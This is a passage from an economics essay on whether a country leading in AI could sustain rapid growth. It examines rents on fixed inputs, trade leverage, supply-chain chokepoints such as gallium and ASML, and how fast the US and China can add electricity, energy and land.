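The leader's lead in production grows from eightfold to 36-fold, but its lead in income falls to less than twofold because the leader pays the follower for its R. Both countries have more income than before. Whether the fixed input has narrowed the lead therefore depends on whether production or income is the relevant measure. Production on a country's own soil may matter more in a war, while income matters more for what its people can buy.

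The follower receives this income only if it still owns its R. A unit of R earned 0.1 a year at the start, when both countries had few machines, and now earns 4.5. A leader that foresaw the scarcity could buy foreign land and mines while they were cheap, then keep both the production and the rent. Foreign governments might refuse to sell, or might tax or seize the assets later.

When automation makes other goods cheaper, rents on fixed goods can rise or fall. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models people who divide their spending between an automated good and a fixed one. Automation raises the rent on the fixed good exactly when it lowers total real spending on the automated good, because people then have more money to bid for the fixed one. If robots became cheap and people bought so many that they spent more on them in total, rents would fall.

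Trade could also narrow a lead without any fixed input. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) assumes that each country specialises in certain goods. A country that accumulates capital faster than others sells more of its goods, which lowers their world price. That reduces the return on its capital and discourages further investment. This keeps the gaps between countries stable even if adding machines never makes them less productive and technology never spreads. The effect would be weaker for a leader that kept inventing new products or stopped depending on exports. Other trade models give the opposite result, because better prices for poor countries' exports can reduce those countries' incentive to invest.

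### Why production might spread abroad

A lead could also narrow long before any ceiling if, as Davidson expects, the leader sells AI labour to the countries that have most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson imagines American AI systems directing German workers, who use existing German factories and machines to build robots. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI, and expects this pattern to perpetuate itself.

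If only one American AI company were selling, it could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several competed, the German factory owners might take most of them. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of revenue and perhaps their customers to Chinese competitors.

Davidson also raises several doubts about this argument. Even with production abroad, American companies might capture most of the profits and use them to buy up the world's factories. Much of the output would then be produced in Germany but owned in America. The companies might also instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology.

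The argument is most persuasive for the first few doublings, when existing factories are still a large share of the total. Suppose the leader has a quarter of the world's factories and expands alone. After five doublings it has eight times as many as the whole world had at the start, and the old factories abroad are less than a tenth of the total. A leader willing to grow more slowly at first could therefore build at home and soon have little need of foreign factories, though it could not replace foreign land or ore in the same way.

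Keeping the technology at home would be difficult. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting key machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, workers left anyway and people smuggled out machines and blueprints, until the government repealed the bans as futile. Britain's lead still grew, because most other countries took much longer to industrialise even when they could get the machines.

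## The view that whoever controls scarce inputs gains power

If machines became cheap, owning them would matter less. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many old capital goods could lose value relative to natural resources or the legal rights to them. In a competitive market, a robot sells for about what it costs to make, and that cost would keep falling if robots made the robots. Nobody can manufacture more land, so its price depends on demand. In the earlier example of two countries that trade freely, the follower has hardly any machinery but receives about a third of their joint income because it owns half of the fixed input.

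Governments could collect much of this income. A tax on wages or investment discourages people from working or building, but land does not disappear when a government taxes it. Shulman therefore thinks that once natural resources limited the economy, a government could auction the right to use them without reducing output much. Citizens might not benefit, though. He contrasts Norway and Alaska, which have shared their oil revenue fairly widely, with countries where a small elite steals it.

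Resource owners have often done worse than this view suggests. In the late 1940s the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer argued that raw materials become cheaper relative to manufactured goods over the long run, and later statistical studies have partly supported this. A common explanation is that people spend a smaller share of their income on food and other raw products as they grow richer. That might not apply to an automated economy, where most of the demand for ore would come from building more machines. But if mining also became much cheaper, owners of ordinary deposits could still gain less than they expected.

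### Rent and leverage

Economists call the income an owner receives because an input is scarce rent. Supplier leverage depends instead on a credible threat to withhold the input. A thousand landowners may all charge high rents, but none can demand political concessions, because a tenant turned away by one can go to another. By contrast, the only maker of a cheap part may earn little from it and still be able to stop its customers' production.

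In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that trade gives a large country political power over a partner when ending the trade would hurt the partner much more. In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought heavily from the smaller countries of Eastern Europe, often at more than world prices. Hirschman accepted that these high prices could help Germany gain influence but denied that they were necessary. *Beyond asymmetry* (Hirschman 2009, first published in 1978), his critical look back at the 1945 book, describes its subject as the asymmetries in economic relations and the ways governments might manipulate them.

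In Hirschman's main example, the powerful country was the big customer, so the theory does not automatically favour sellers of raw materials. If a leading economy with a quarter of world output doubled its output five times while other economies' output stayed constant, it would produce 91 per cent of the total, and a mining country would have hardly anyone else to sell to.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and move its purchases to reliable partners, leaving it less exposed to foreign pressure. According to an essay on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, governments are doing this today when they stockpile rare earths and try to make more of their own chips.

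The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that looking at pairs of trading partners misses an important source of power. Companies save money by sharing a few hubs, such as SWIFT, which banks worldwide use to send each other payment messages. A government with authority over a hub can shut others out of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the underlying condition as one in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

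To use its position, a government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. The European Union has lacked these in finance and could control SWIFT only when all its members agreed on sanctions. Farrell and Newman also say that the theory does not fit every market. Oil has so many sellers that no one can control the trade from a single point, and the same is probably true of other commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Their argument therefore gives much more reason to worry about a mineral with one dominant refiner than about ore or fuel in general.

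A threat to withhold an input can work only if there are few suppliers or one government can direct most of them. The buyer must also have poor substitutes and a stockpile too small to last until new supply arrives. Finally, the supplier must be able to bear the lost sales for longer than the buyer can bear the shortage. A country that earned most of its export income from the leader might give in first, unless it had large savings or the leader's rivals made up the loss.

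### What an input worth 1 per cent of costs can do

Suppose an input accounts for 1 per cent of an economy's costs and its suppliers halve their deliveries. Let R be the quantity of the input and K the quantity of everything else, both as multiples of their starting amounts. If e is the elasticity of substitution, output is:

Y = (0.99K^r + 0.01R^r)^(1/r), where r = (e − 1)/e

When e is 1, the equation becomes Y = K^0.99 R^0.01. K stays at 1 throughout, and R falls to 0.5, or to 0.1 in the last column.

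| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost when deliveries halve | Price of the input after halving | Sellers' revenue after halving | Output lost when deliveries fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 2 times | About the same | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 4 times | 2 times | 8% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 137 times | 69 times | 83% |

The input is equally cheap at the start in all three cases, but halving the quantity reduces the economy's output by between 0.7 and 18 per cent, depending on the case. A low price is therefore no evidence that an economy can manage without an input, and neither is mining's small share of American output.

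The revenue column shows that sellers who act together earn more by selling less if the elasticity is below one. A partial cut can therefore be a profitable threat, but a complete embargo brings in no revenue.

Sellers could instead keep the old price and ration deliveries. If the elasticity is 0.1, an economy with an output of 100 would then lose 18 because it lacked supplies that used to cost 0.5. To get them back, buyers could justify paying up to 36 times the old price or conceding something other than money. If the elasticity is 0.5, the missing supplies are worth only about twice the old price, so the sellers have little bargaining power.

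Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on the supply chains behind AI, argues that the danger with an input such as the metal gallium lies in losing it rather than in paying more for it. By a standard result, a slight rise in an input's price raises the cost of the finished product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium makes up a negligible share of the cost of the chips that need it, so even a large price rise hardly changes what they cost to make. But a manufacturer who cannot get any gallium cannot make those chips at all.

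The cost rule is exact only for small changes, however, because an input's share of costs can itself change. If substitutes are poor enough, a shortage makes the input so expensive that its sellers receive a larger share of the economy's income. In the bottom row of the table, that share rises from 1 to 84 per cent when deliveries halve.

How realistic each row is depends mostly on how long producers have to adjust. In the first weeks of a shortage, a factory can hardly change its designs, so the elasticity is close to zero. Over several years it may be much higher. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that doubling the price of heavy rare earths would reduce the amount used in certain magnets by about 43 per cent. For an input with a small cost share, that implies an elasticity of about 0.8.

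Producers more often use less of a material than abandon it. Many in the metals industry expected manufacturers to switch from copper to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. According to Akimitsu, copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years, but manufacturers have not made the switch. Substitution has gone further with cobalt. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 per cent of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. That is quick by industrial standards, but an economy doubling every 1.2 years would grow 18-fold in those five years.

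### Where the AI supply chain is concentrated

Akimitsu's main contribution is to measure every stage of the chain on one scale, the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, using figures as of July 2026. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000 and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

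| Stage or material | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (one firm) | About 1,150 |
| Copper mining | 23% (Chile) | 1,206 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC, of Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, of the Netherlands) | About 10,000 |

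The index for the two metals treats each country as one supplier, because a government can control exports by all the firms on its territory. The other rows treat each firm as a separate supplier. Regulators pay most attention to AI models, which have the least concentrated market in the table. They could do little about the most concentrated stages, since an American competition authority cannot break up a foreign industry. Akimitsu therefore expects governments to rely on export controls and subsidies for new suppliers.

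Akimitsu does not simulate a supply cut-off. The index measures only the first requirement for leverage, that there be few suppliers, and not how much output a buyer would lose. Akimitsu also notes that a supplier with a large share may have little power if others can enter the market easily or if the buyer is powerful. The figures for copper and gallium still show that it is unhelpful to ask whether "minerals" in general are a source of leverage, because one government could stop nearly all new gallium but no government could hold up the world's copper mines alone.

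The chokepoints are also in different countries. A leader in the United States would depend on Taiwan, the Netherlands and China for the last three items in the table. A leader in China would have the gallium but not the packaging or the printing machines. Each might therefore hesitate to cut off the other.

Most mineral chokepoints come from industrial history more than from geology. Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, reserves are spread across more countries than mining is, and mining is spread across more countries than refining. Other countries could build refineries, but private investors have good reason not to, because a dominant refiner can sell below cost until a newcomer fails. The dominant refiner also usually has lower costs after years of practice. Guaranteed purchases or a minimum price could protect the newcomer, but taxpayers or customers would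 pay for them.

Dependence sometimes leads countries to build their own industries. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025) examined trade in 168 groups of products connected with rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. It compared countries' import dependence in 2008–2011 with changes in their export strength in 2020–2023. Countries that relied heavily on imports across these products tended to become stronger exporters, as one would expect if they had learned to make the goods at home.

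Magnets, advanced ceramics and other components followed a different pattern. A country was less likely to develop strong industries that used them if its supply was vulnerable to disruption in its trading partners or in the countries that supplied those partners. The study found correlations, so something else might explain both the supply risk and the weak industries. It also covers about 12 years, far longer than a leader whose economy doubled every year could comfortably wait.

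### Why fast growth cuts both ways

A shortage that stops growth for six months leaves a fast-growing economy further behind than a slow-growing one. An economy that doubles every year would end up about 29 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, while one growing at 2.5 per cent a year would end up only 1.2 per cent smaller. The percentage gap remains until the economy grows faster than it would have done without the shortage.

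The loss can be even larger if growth is accelerating. In Davidson's two-country example, a shortage that stopped the larger country's growth from period 20 to period 24 would leave its lead at about 5-fold instead of 26-fold. A supplier whose own economy grew slowly would lose much less by waiting, so the leader would have more reason to settle.

The same leader might get out of the shortage sooner than any country could today, because it would have a vast number of AI researchers to look for substitutes and of robots to build refineries. Researchers have to find a substitute only once, so a larger economy can more easily spare the researchers to do it. But the economy needs more refineries each time it grows.

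Suppliers' power depends heavily on construction speed, as mines show. According to Akimitsu, a mine at a known deposit usually takes four to five years to build, and it takes a decade or more to get from discovery to first production. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in four years, so a mine sized to meet all of today's demand would meet only a sixteenth of demand when it opened. If robots could build the mine in six months, demand would have grown by only 41 per cent. Fast growth therefore weakens suppliers if building and redesign speed up along with everything else, but strengthens them if permits, drilling or testing still take years.

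### How a leader could escape dependence

Buying foreign mines before the scarcity began would bring a leader the rent, but it would do less to reduce foreign governments' leverage, because they could still stop exports regardless of who owned the mines. Buying mines in several countries would help more than buying a single large one.

The leader could also build a stockpile, but fast growth would use it up quickly. If consumption doubles every year, a stock equal to ten years of today's use lasts about three years, and a one-year stock lasts nine months. Stockpiling is most practical for materials like gallium, which factories use in small amounts. A few years' supply of steel or fuel would be expensive to buy and store.

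The growing economy could also trade AI services for ore. A mining country that refused to sell might lose access to the best medicines, engineering and military technology, so both sides would have something to withhold. The outcome would depend on whether the mining country could get similar AI elsewhere.

Davidson discussed this view with a reader of his essay, using ASML as the example. He thought ASML could bargain hard with an AI company that was six months ahead, because it could wait and deal with the next company. The reader replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson doubted this would be quick. ASML keeps important knowledge in its employees' heads and on machines with no internet connection, and its equipment contains many years' worth of its suppliers' output. He accepted that ASML's position would be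 much weaker if the leader could prevent anyone else from catching up for years.

A supplier's bargaining power depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. If the nearest competitor is six months behind, a supplier that waits for it to catch up loses six months of the benefits of AI, while the leader might lose its whole advantage. If the competitor were five years behind, the supplier would lose far more by waiting.

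The leader might also use force. Another reader pointed out that in 1500 most of the world's raw materials and workers were outside Europe, and competing Europeans wanted both. Europeans conquered many of the owners, who on a simple view of bargaining should have captured most of the gains. Force works better for taking ore than for acquiring know-how, because engineers can flee or refuse to cooperate and a deposit can't be moved. Using force would be far more dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons. The United States cannot dictate to Russia or North Korea, which both have them, even though its economy is about 15 times Russia's and about 1,000 times North Korea's.

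If the leader could escape dependence in these ways, it might not need to be large. The reader who argued with Davidson about ASML thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start in AI of several years, or perhaps only several months, and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict embargo. It would sell software, drugs, films and consulting, and spend the proceeds on minerals and physical labour. With these it would build a robot industry that could expand on its own, after which it would no longer need to sell anything.

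The reader's example was Israel with a six-month lead over the United States. The reader conceded that the United States would probably catch up too quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power, as it does in the example. The reader also thought an embargo might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material a country needs to start a robot economy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that amount, but a country with few mines and factories would presumably have to import much of it, which would make an embargo hard to withstand.

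Other governments would find such an embargo hard to maintain, because the worse the shortage, the more the leader would pay anyone who broke the embargo. In the calculation above with an elasticity of 0.1, halving the supply of a cheap input raised its price 137-fold, and at that price a smuggler could make a fortune from a single shipment. An embargo on gallium would mainly require one government to enforce it, while an embargo on copper would require many, including some that had little to fear from the leader and badly needed the money.

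Suppliers would also have to act early, while the leader still needed what they sold. Shulman gives the Netherlands as an example. Dutch machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, but American companies build the leading AI models. He advises Dutch politicians to seek assurances now, perhaps in a treaty, that their country will share in the benefits. But by the time the United States had to keep such a promise, it might be able to make the machines itself.

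## How fast a country can add electricity

A growing country could not stockpile years' worth of electricity as it could gallium, and every mine, refinery and robot factory runs on electricity. Binder's growth rates are therefore possible only if a country can build power stations and grids nearly as fast as its output grows.

### What the United States and China build now

Statisticians measure electricity in two ways. Capacity, in gigawatts (GW), is the most that power plants can produce at any moment. Generation, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), is the amount they produce over a period. A solar farm produces nothing at night, so over a year it generates much less than a nuclear plant of the same capacity.

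The United States generated 4,425 billion kWh of electricity in 2025, according to the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. The EIA expects generation to rise by 2.6 per cent in 2026, mainly because of a hot summer and growing demand from businesses, including data centres, and by 1.2 per cent in 2027. At 2.6 per cent a year, generation would double in 27 years. China used 10,400 billion kWh in 2025, according to *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

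The table's figures for new American plants come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) for solar and from a federal regulator's count, reported by Utility Dive (2026), for wind and gas. The figures for new Chinese plants are official ones, taken from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) for solar and wind and from CEEP, an energy research centre at the Beijing Institute of Technology, for plants that burn fuel.

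| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4,425 billion kWh generated | 10,400 billion kWh used |
| Increase over 2024 | 2.7% | 5% |
| New solar | 27 GW | 315 GW |
| New wind | 5.5 GW (to November) | 119 GW |
| New fuel-burning plants | 4 GW (to November) | 65 GW (to October) |

The American solar figure leaves out rooftop panels. American operators also added 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate any.

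China's electricity use rose by about 500 billion kWh in 2025, more than four times the rise in American generation. At 5 per cent a year, China's supply would still take 14 years to double.

Capacity figures overstate how fast China is adding electricity. Wind and solar made up 47 per cent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 per cent of the electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Total capacity had reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026, 10.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). But the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of the year, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). The larger generating companies produced only 1.8 per cent more electricity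 over those months.

### Why new supply takes years

American developers planned to add 64 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Energy Central's *Developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). They added 53 GW, which was still the most since 2002. They planned to add 86 GW in 2026, including 43 GW of solar, but in November EIA forecast that solar capacity would rise by only 31 GW. Battery additions have stayed closer to plan. Developers planned 24 GW for 2026, and EIA (2026) counted 8.3 GW in the first half of the year and expected another 14 GW in the second.

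Large gas plants are slower to add than solar farms. TMIA's *So much solar* (2026) counts 207 solar farms but only three combined-cycle gas plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, among the American power plants completed in the first half of 2026. The main wave of new gas plants is still a few years away.

The supply of gas turbines limits how fast new plants can be built. Casey Handmer, who founded the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, told Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that buyers had already claimed the turbines due before about 2030. Handmer also expects shortages of transformers and grid capacity, and describes years of lawsuits over land for new power lines. Terraform depends on cheap solar power, so Handmer benefits if gas looks scarce, but the small number of completed gas plants is consistent with this account.

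AI companies can outbid most other buyers for turbines, because Handmer estimates that electricity is only about a tenth of their cost of running a model. They can also avoid waiting for the grid, as the AI company xAI did when it powered a data centre in Memphis with generators delivered by truck. This gets one company its power sooner, but it adds little to national supply while the turbine factories are fully booked. Even in a scenario with faster data-centre growth, EIA thought extra capacity was unlikely in the short term, because planning, construction and grid connection take so long.

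Residents can also stop projects. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

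These votes alone would do little to slow an industrial expansion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres make up only about 0.5 per cent of the output of an economy growing at its maximum rate. But power stations and smelters can provoke the same complaints, and a fast-growing economy would need far more of them.

### Do authoritarian governments build faster?

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian regimes have a structural advantage in industrial growth. The obvious reason to think they do is that a government that can take land and ignore residents' objections can build power lines without years of litigation. With such an advantage, a country might win the industrial race even if it lost the race to human-level AI.

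China's record gives this argument some support. REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026) attributes the growth of Chinese renewable power to state planning, industrial policy and subsidies. China also built 65 GW of fuel-burning plants in ten months, while the United States built about 4 GW of gas plants in eleven, and cheap solar panels cannot explain that gap. Faster growth in China's electricity demand explains part of it, however, since American utilities had less reason to build.

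Prices seem to matter at least as much as political power. In 2025 China began to replace guaranteed prices for solar power with market prices. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, and building then slowed sharply over the summer, according to Mercom India's *China's Solar Growth Rebounds in October with 12.6 GW New Capacity*. The official totals imply that China added about 350 GW of solar in the year to October 2025 and about 190 GW in the next, although the government had the same power over land and residents in both years.

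Developers in Texas planned to add about 17 GW of large solar farms in 2026, or roughly 0.55 kilowatts per resident. China added about 0.22 kilowatts per resident in its record year. Even if the developers finished only 70 per cent of what they planned, Texas, a state with elections and courts, would be adding solar faster per person than China ever has. But Texas has limits too, and has paused connecting new data-centre projects to its grid.

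A democracy may therefore need only some regions that welcome construction. Binder argues that if one American state's regulations kept robots out, the factories would move to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits. The same could happen with solar farms that supply factories on the same site. But long power lines need permission from every community along the route, so a government that can override objections has a real advantage in building them.

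### The first doublings

Binder's maximum growth rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Another model starts from today's American economy, divided into 71 industries, and calculates how quickly it could reach that mix after full automation without cutting anyone's consumption. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because the country makes little of either now. Utilities, which supply electricity, expand the slowest of the industries that growth depends on. They need a lot of capital, and they already make up a large part of the economy, so diverting resources from elsewhere expands them less.

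If factories ran around the clock and new plants started work immediately, utilities would double in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would save at most a few months.

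The share of output that investors commit at the start matters less than one might expect. Suppose an automated sector starts from nothing, reinvests everything it makes, and receives outside investment of I a year. If its growth rate is g, its capital after t years is:

K = (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

The exponential term soon dominates, so lower investment, I, mostly delays the take-off. Binder estimates that total output would double in about five years if the sector received 13 per cent of GDP each year, and in about twelve years with only 0.1 per cent. Public opposition that kept investment low would therefore delay the expansion but not prevent it. However, a country could fall far behind in those seven extra years, because a rival whose output doubled every 1.2 years would double it almost six times.

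Doubling electricity in four years means raising supply by 19 per cent a year. The United States would have to add an average of 1,100 billion kWh of annual generation each year, more than twice what China added in 2025. If all of it came from solar farms as productive as today's American ones, developers would have to install about 520 GW a year, 19 times what they installed in 2025. According to REN21, China installed 315 GW of solar that year, more than half of the world's new solar capacity, so the United States would have to install most of the world's 2025 total every year.

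That is a huge increase, but some equipment has already multiplied at this pace without robot workers. China's total generating capacity grew by 17 per cent in the year to October 2025, and would double in a little over four years at that rate. The EIA reports that American battery capacity grew by an average of 70 per cent a year over three years, doubling about every 16 months. Neither example shows that generation can grow so fast, because solar panels, which count towards China's total, produce power for only part of the day, and batteries produce none.

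### When the oil runs short

Growth on this scale would also use up fuel. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the oil needed to build a larger stock of buildings and machines. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly a third of the oil used to date, 500 billion barrels, went into building the current stock, and the rest went to cars, heating and other daily uses.

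Doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including transport fuel and chemicals used during construction. This is possible but would use up most of the cheap oil. Expanding the stock fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than remains. If oil use scales in proportion, the oil would run out when the capital stock reached about three times today's level. With the first doubling taking four years and the second two, as above, that would happen about five years into the expansion.

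Natural gas would last longer, because the world has extracted only about 16 per cent of what it could recover. Its supply would become a serious constraint at eight to ten times today's capital stock. Coal could support a much larger economy, but burning that much of it would cause catastrophic climate damage.

An economy could instead run on electricity from other sources. Binder removes fossil fuels from every industry in the model and replaces every three units of fuel energy with one unit of electricity, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raises demand for electricity by 42 per cent. The next table gives the resulting growth rates at projected 2030 costs for wind, nuclear and solar, leaving out construction delays and consumption.

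| Energy source | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| Wind | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

At 2023 costs, solar with batteries gives only 0.37, or a doubling every 1.9 years.

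Even the lower figures may be too high for an economy that relied on solar alone. They assume factories run day and night, but four hours of storage does not last until morning. Binder acknowledges that a real grid would combine several sources and need transmission and backup that the model omits. Some gas or nuclear power at night would reduce the problem.

The gap between the first and last rows could be enough to give one country a lead over another. If two countries started equal, and one burned its own coal and gas while the other used solar power and batteries, the first would have more than five times the output of the second after five years. All countries would share the climate damage, so a government under competitive pressure might burn the fuel anyway.

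### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days.

Energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy used to build it, limits growth even if every other input is unlimited. A system with a payback time of T years can generate enough energy to build at most 1/T copies of itself a year, so its growth rate cannot exceed 1/T. Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year, which limits growth to 1 a year, a doubling time of about eight months. Counting all the energy that electricity suppliers need indirectly, Binder calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for an economy powered by today's solar farms. Its growth rate could not exceed 0.64 a year, however efficient its other industries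 became.

Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, which a fast-growing economy would not need. Binder therefore designed a minimal system for one year of use. Thin plastic film carrying the solar cells rolls out across the ground, and steel staples hold it down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, supply power at night, and bare aluminium lines carry it 1,000 km. Building the system takes 0.90 MJ for each watt of average power. One watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so the system delivers as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

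Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and power lines. The payback time rises to 28 days with 3,000 km lines and falls to about four days with no long-distance lines. A country with empty, sunny land near its factories would therefore have an advantage over one that brought its power from a distant desert.

Some of the parts are unproven. The cells stack two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well even in a thin film, and no factory makes them at scale. Binder assumes that finished panels would convert about 25 per cent of sunlight into electricity. The laboratory record for a single cell is 28 per cent. The battery needs a catalyst that works for a year, but researchers have shown that it lasts only hundreds of hours. An AI model estimated the factories' weight and building time, so those figures are rougher than the physics.

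If factories cost no energy, a payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every seven days. But smelters and assembly plants take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has to recover it quickly, because most of its factories are new and have not produced much yet. Faster growth makes the average factory younger, which raises the energy cost of each panel. Binder estimates the full payback time in days as:

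T = 10.4 + 154g

Here g is the growth rate per day. At the maximum rate, g times T equals one, so g is 0.054 a day and the doubling time is 13 days. The time needed to process materials and build factories lengthens this to 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be 32 days even before those delays. Transport adds further delay, but even if materials waited up to twelve days at each link in the supply chain, the lighter designs would still double within about a month.

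These figures are limits on energy supply, and other industries might expand more slowly. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to multiply because their supply chains are longer. In the version of the model that lets producers adapt their methods to robots, making energy free would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The minimal system also requires technology and robot labour that a leader would not have in abundance during its first four-year doubling.

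### What would have to come from abroad

For the first doublings, the United States could fuel its power plants largely from domestic sources. It mined 528 million short tons of coal in 2025 and burned 451 million, according to the EIA, and it exports natural gas. Its weak point is equipment. Patel estimates that China makes about 20 times as many solar panels a year as the United States, and suggests that China could restrict exports of panels and batteries as the United States does with chips. Handmer thinks American panel makers are perhaps five years behind and that the country could build a complete supply chain in two years with unlimited money. Patel replied that such predictions assume wartime urgency.

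A ban on panel exports would hurt less at first than a ban on fuel exports, because installed panels keep working for decades, while a gas plant stops when its fuel runs out. But a country that planned to double its electricity supply with imported panels would lose the supply it meant to add. The United States would then have to rely on gas, and on turbines that other buyers have already ordered, until its own panel factories were ready.

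China is in nearly the opposite position. It can make its own solar panels, but it imports large amounts of oil by tanker from the Middle East, along routes that Handmer doubts its navy could defend. Cheap electricity cannot replace this oil immediately, because Chinese vehicles and chemical plants still need it. Electric vehicles would reduce that need, as would the synthetic fuel that Handmer's company is trying to make from solar power. Handmer accepts that the synthetic fuel technology would help China more than the United States.

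Today's growth rates do not show how fast an automated country could build, since people still do nearly all the construction and neither country has needed to double its supply in four years. A better test would be a region where robots made and installed most of the power equipment and demand far exceeded supply. If the electricity it generated grew by about 19 per cent a year for several years, Binder's timetable for the first doubling would be realistic. If growth stayed near China's 5 per cent while finished equipment waited for permits and grid connections, those delays would be the main obstacle, and more robots could not remove them.

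## How many doublings a country's land, water and heat budget allow

A country that could build power stations fast enough would eventually run out of places to put them. How soon depends on how much electricity it uses now, how much land it has, and how much electricity each square metre can supply.

### Covering a country with solar farms

American power plants generated 4,425 billion kWh in 2025, which averages 0.5 terawatts (TW), or half a trillion watts, over the year's 8,760 hours. Other official measures hardly change that average. EIA's *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* adds 93 billion kWh from rooftop and other small solar systems, and Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) reports EIA's consumption figure of 4,195 billion kWh.

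Five doublings would bring the average to 16 TW, almost as much as the 18 TW of energy of every kind that the whole world uses today. If each square metre of solar farm supplied 20 watts on average, the farms would cover about 800,000 square kilometres, or 9 per cent of American land. Farms covering the entire country would supply 183 TW, about 360 times today's generation. The number of doublings needed to reach that point is:

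N = log2(land area × watts per square metre / current use)

For the United States, N is 8.5. Because N is logarithmic, large errors in the assumptions change it only a little. Panels that produced twice as much would add one doubling, and putting half the land off limits would remove one.

The table repeats the calculation for China and for Singapore, which uses roughly 57 billion kWh a year on about 740 square kilometres.

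| | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average electricity use | 0.5 TW | 1.2 TW | 0.0065 TW |
| Land needed after five doublings, at 20 W per square metre | 9% of the country | 20% of the country | 14 times the country |
| Doublings until the land is full, at 10 W | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Doublings until the land is full, at 20 W | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Doublings until the land is full, at 40 W | 9.5 | 8.3 | 2.2 |

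Today's solar farms produce less than 20 watts per square metre on average. pv magazine (2025) reports on a study of 719 farms in the western United States that used a neural network to trace each site's outline, including access roads, fences and buffer zones. The farms had 24.7 watts of capacity per square metre. American solar farms produce about a quarter of their capacity on average, so these would produce about 6 watts per square metre.

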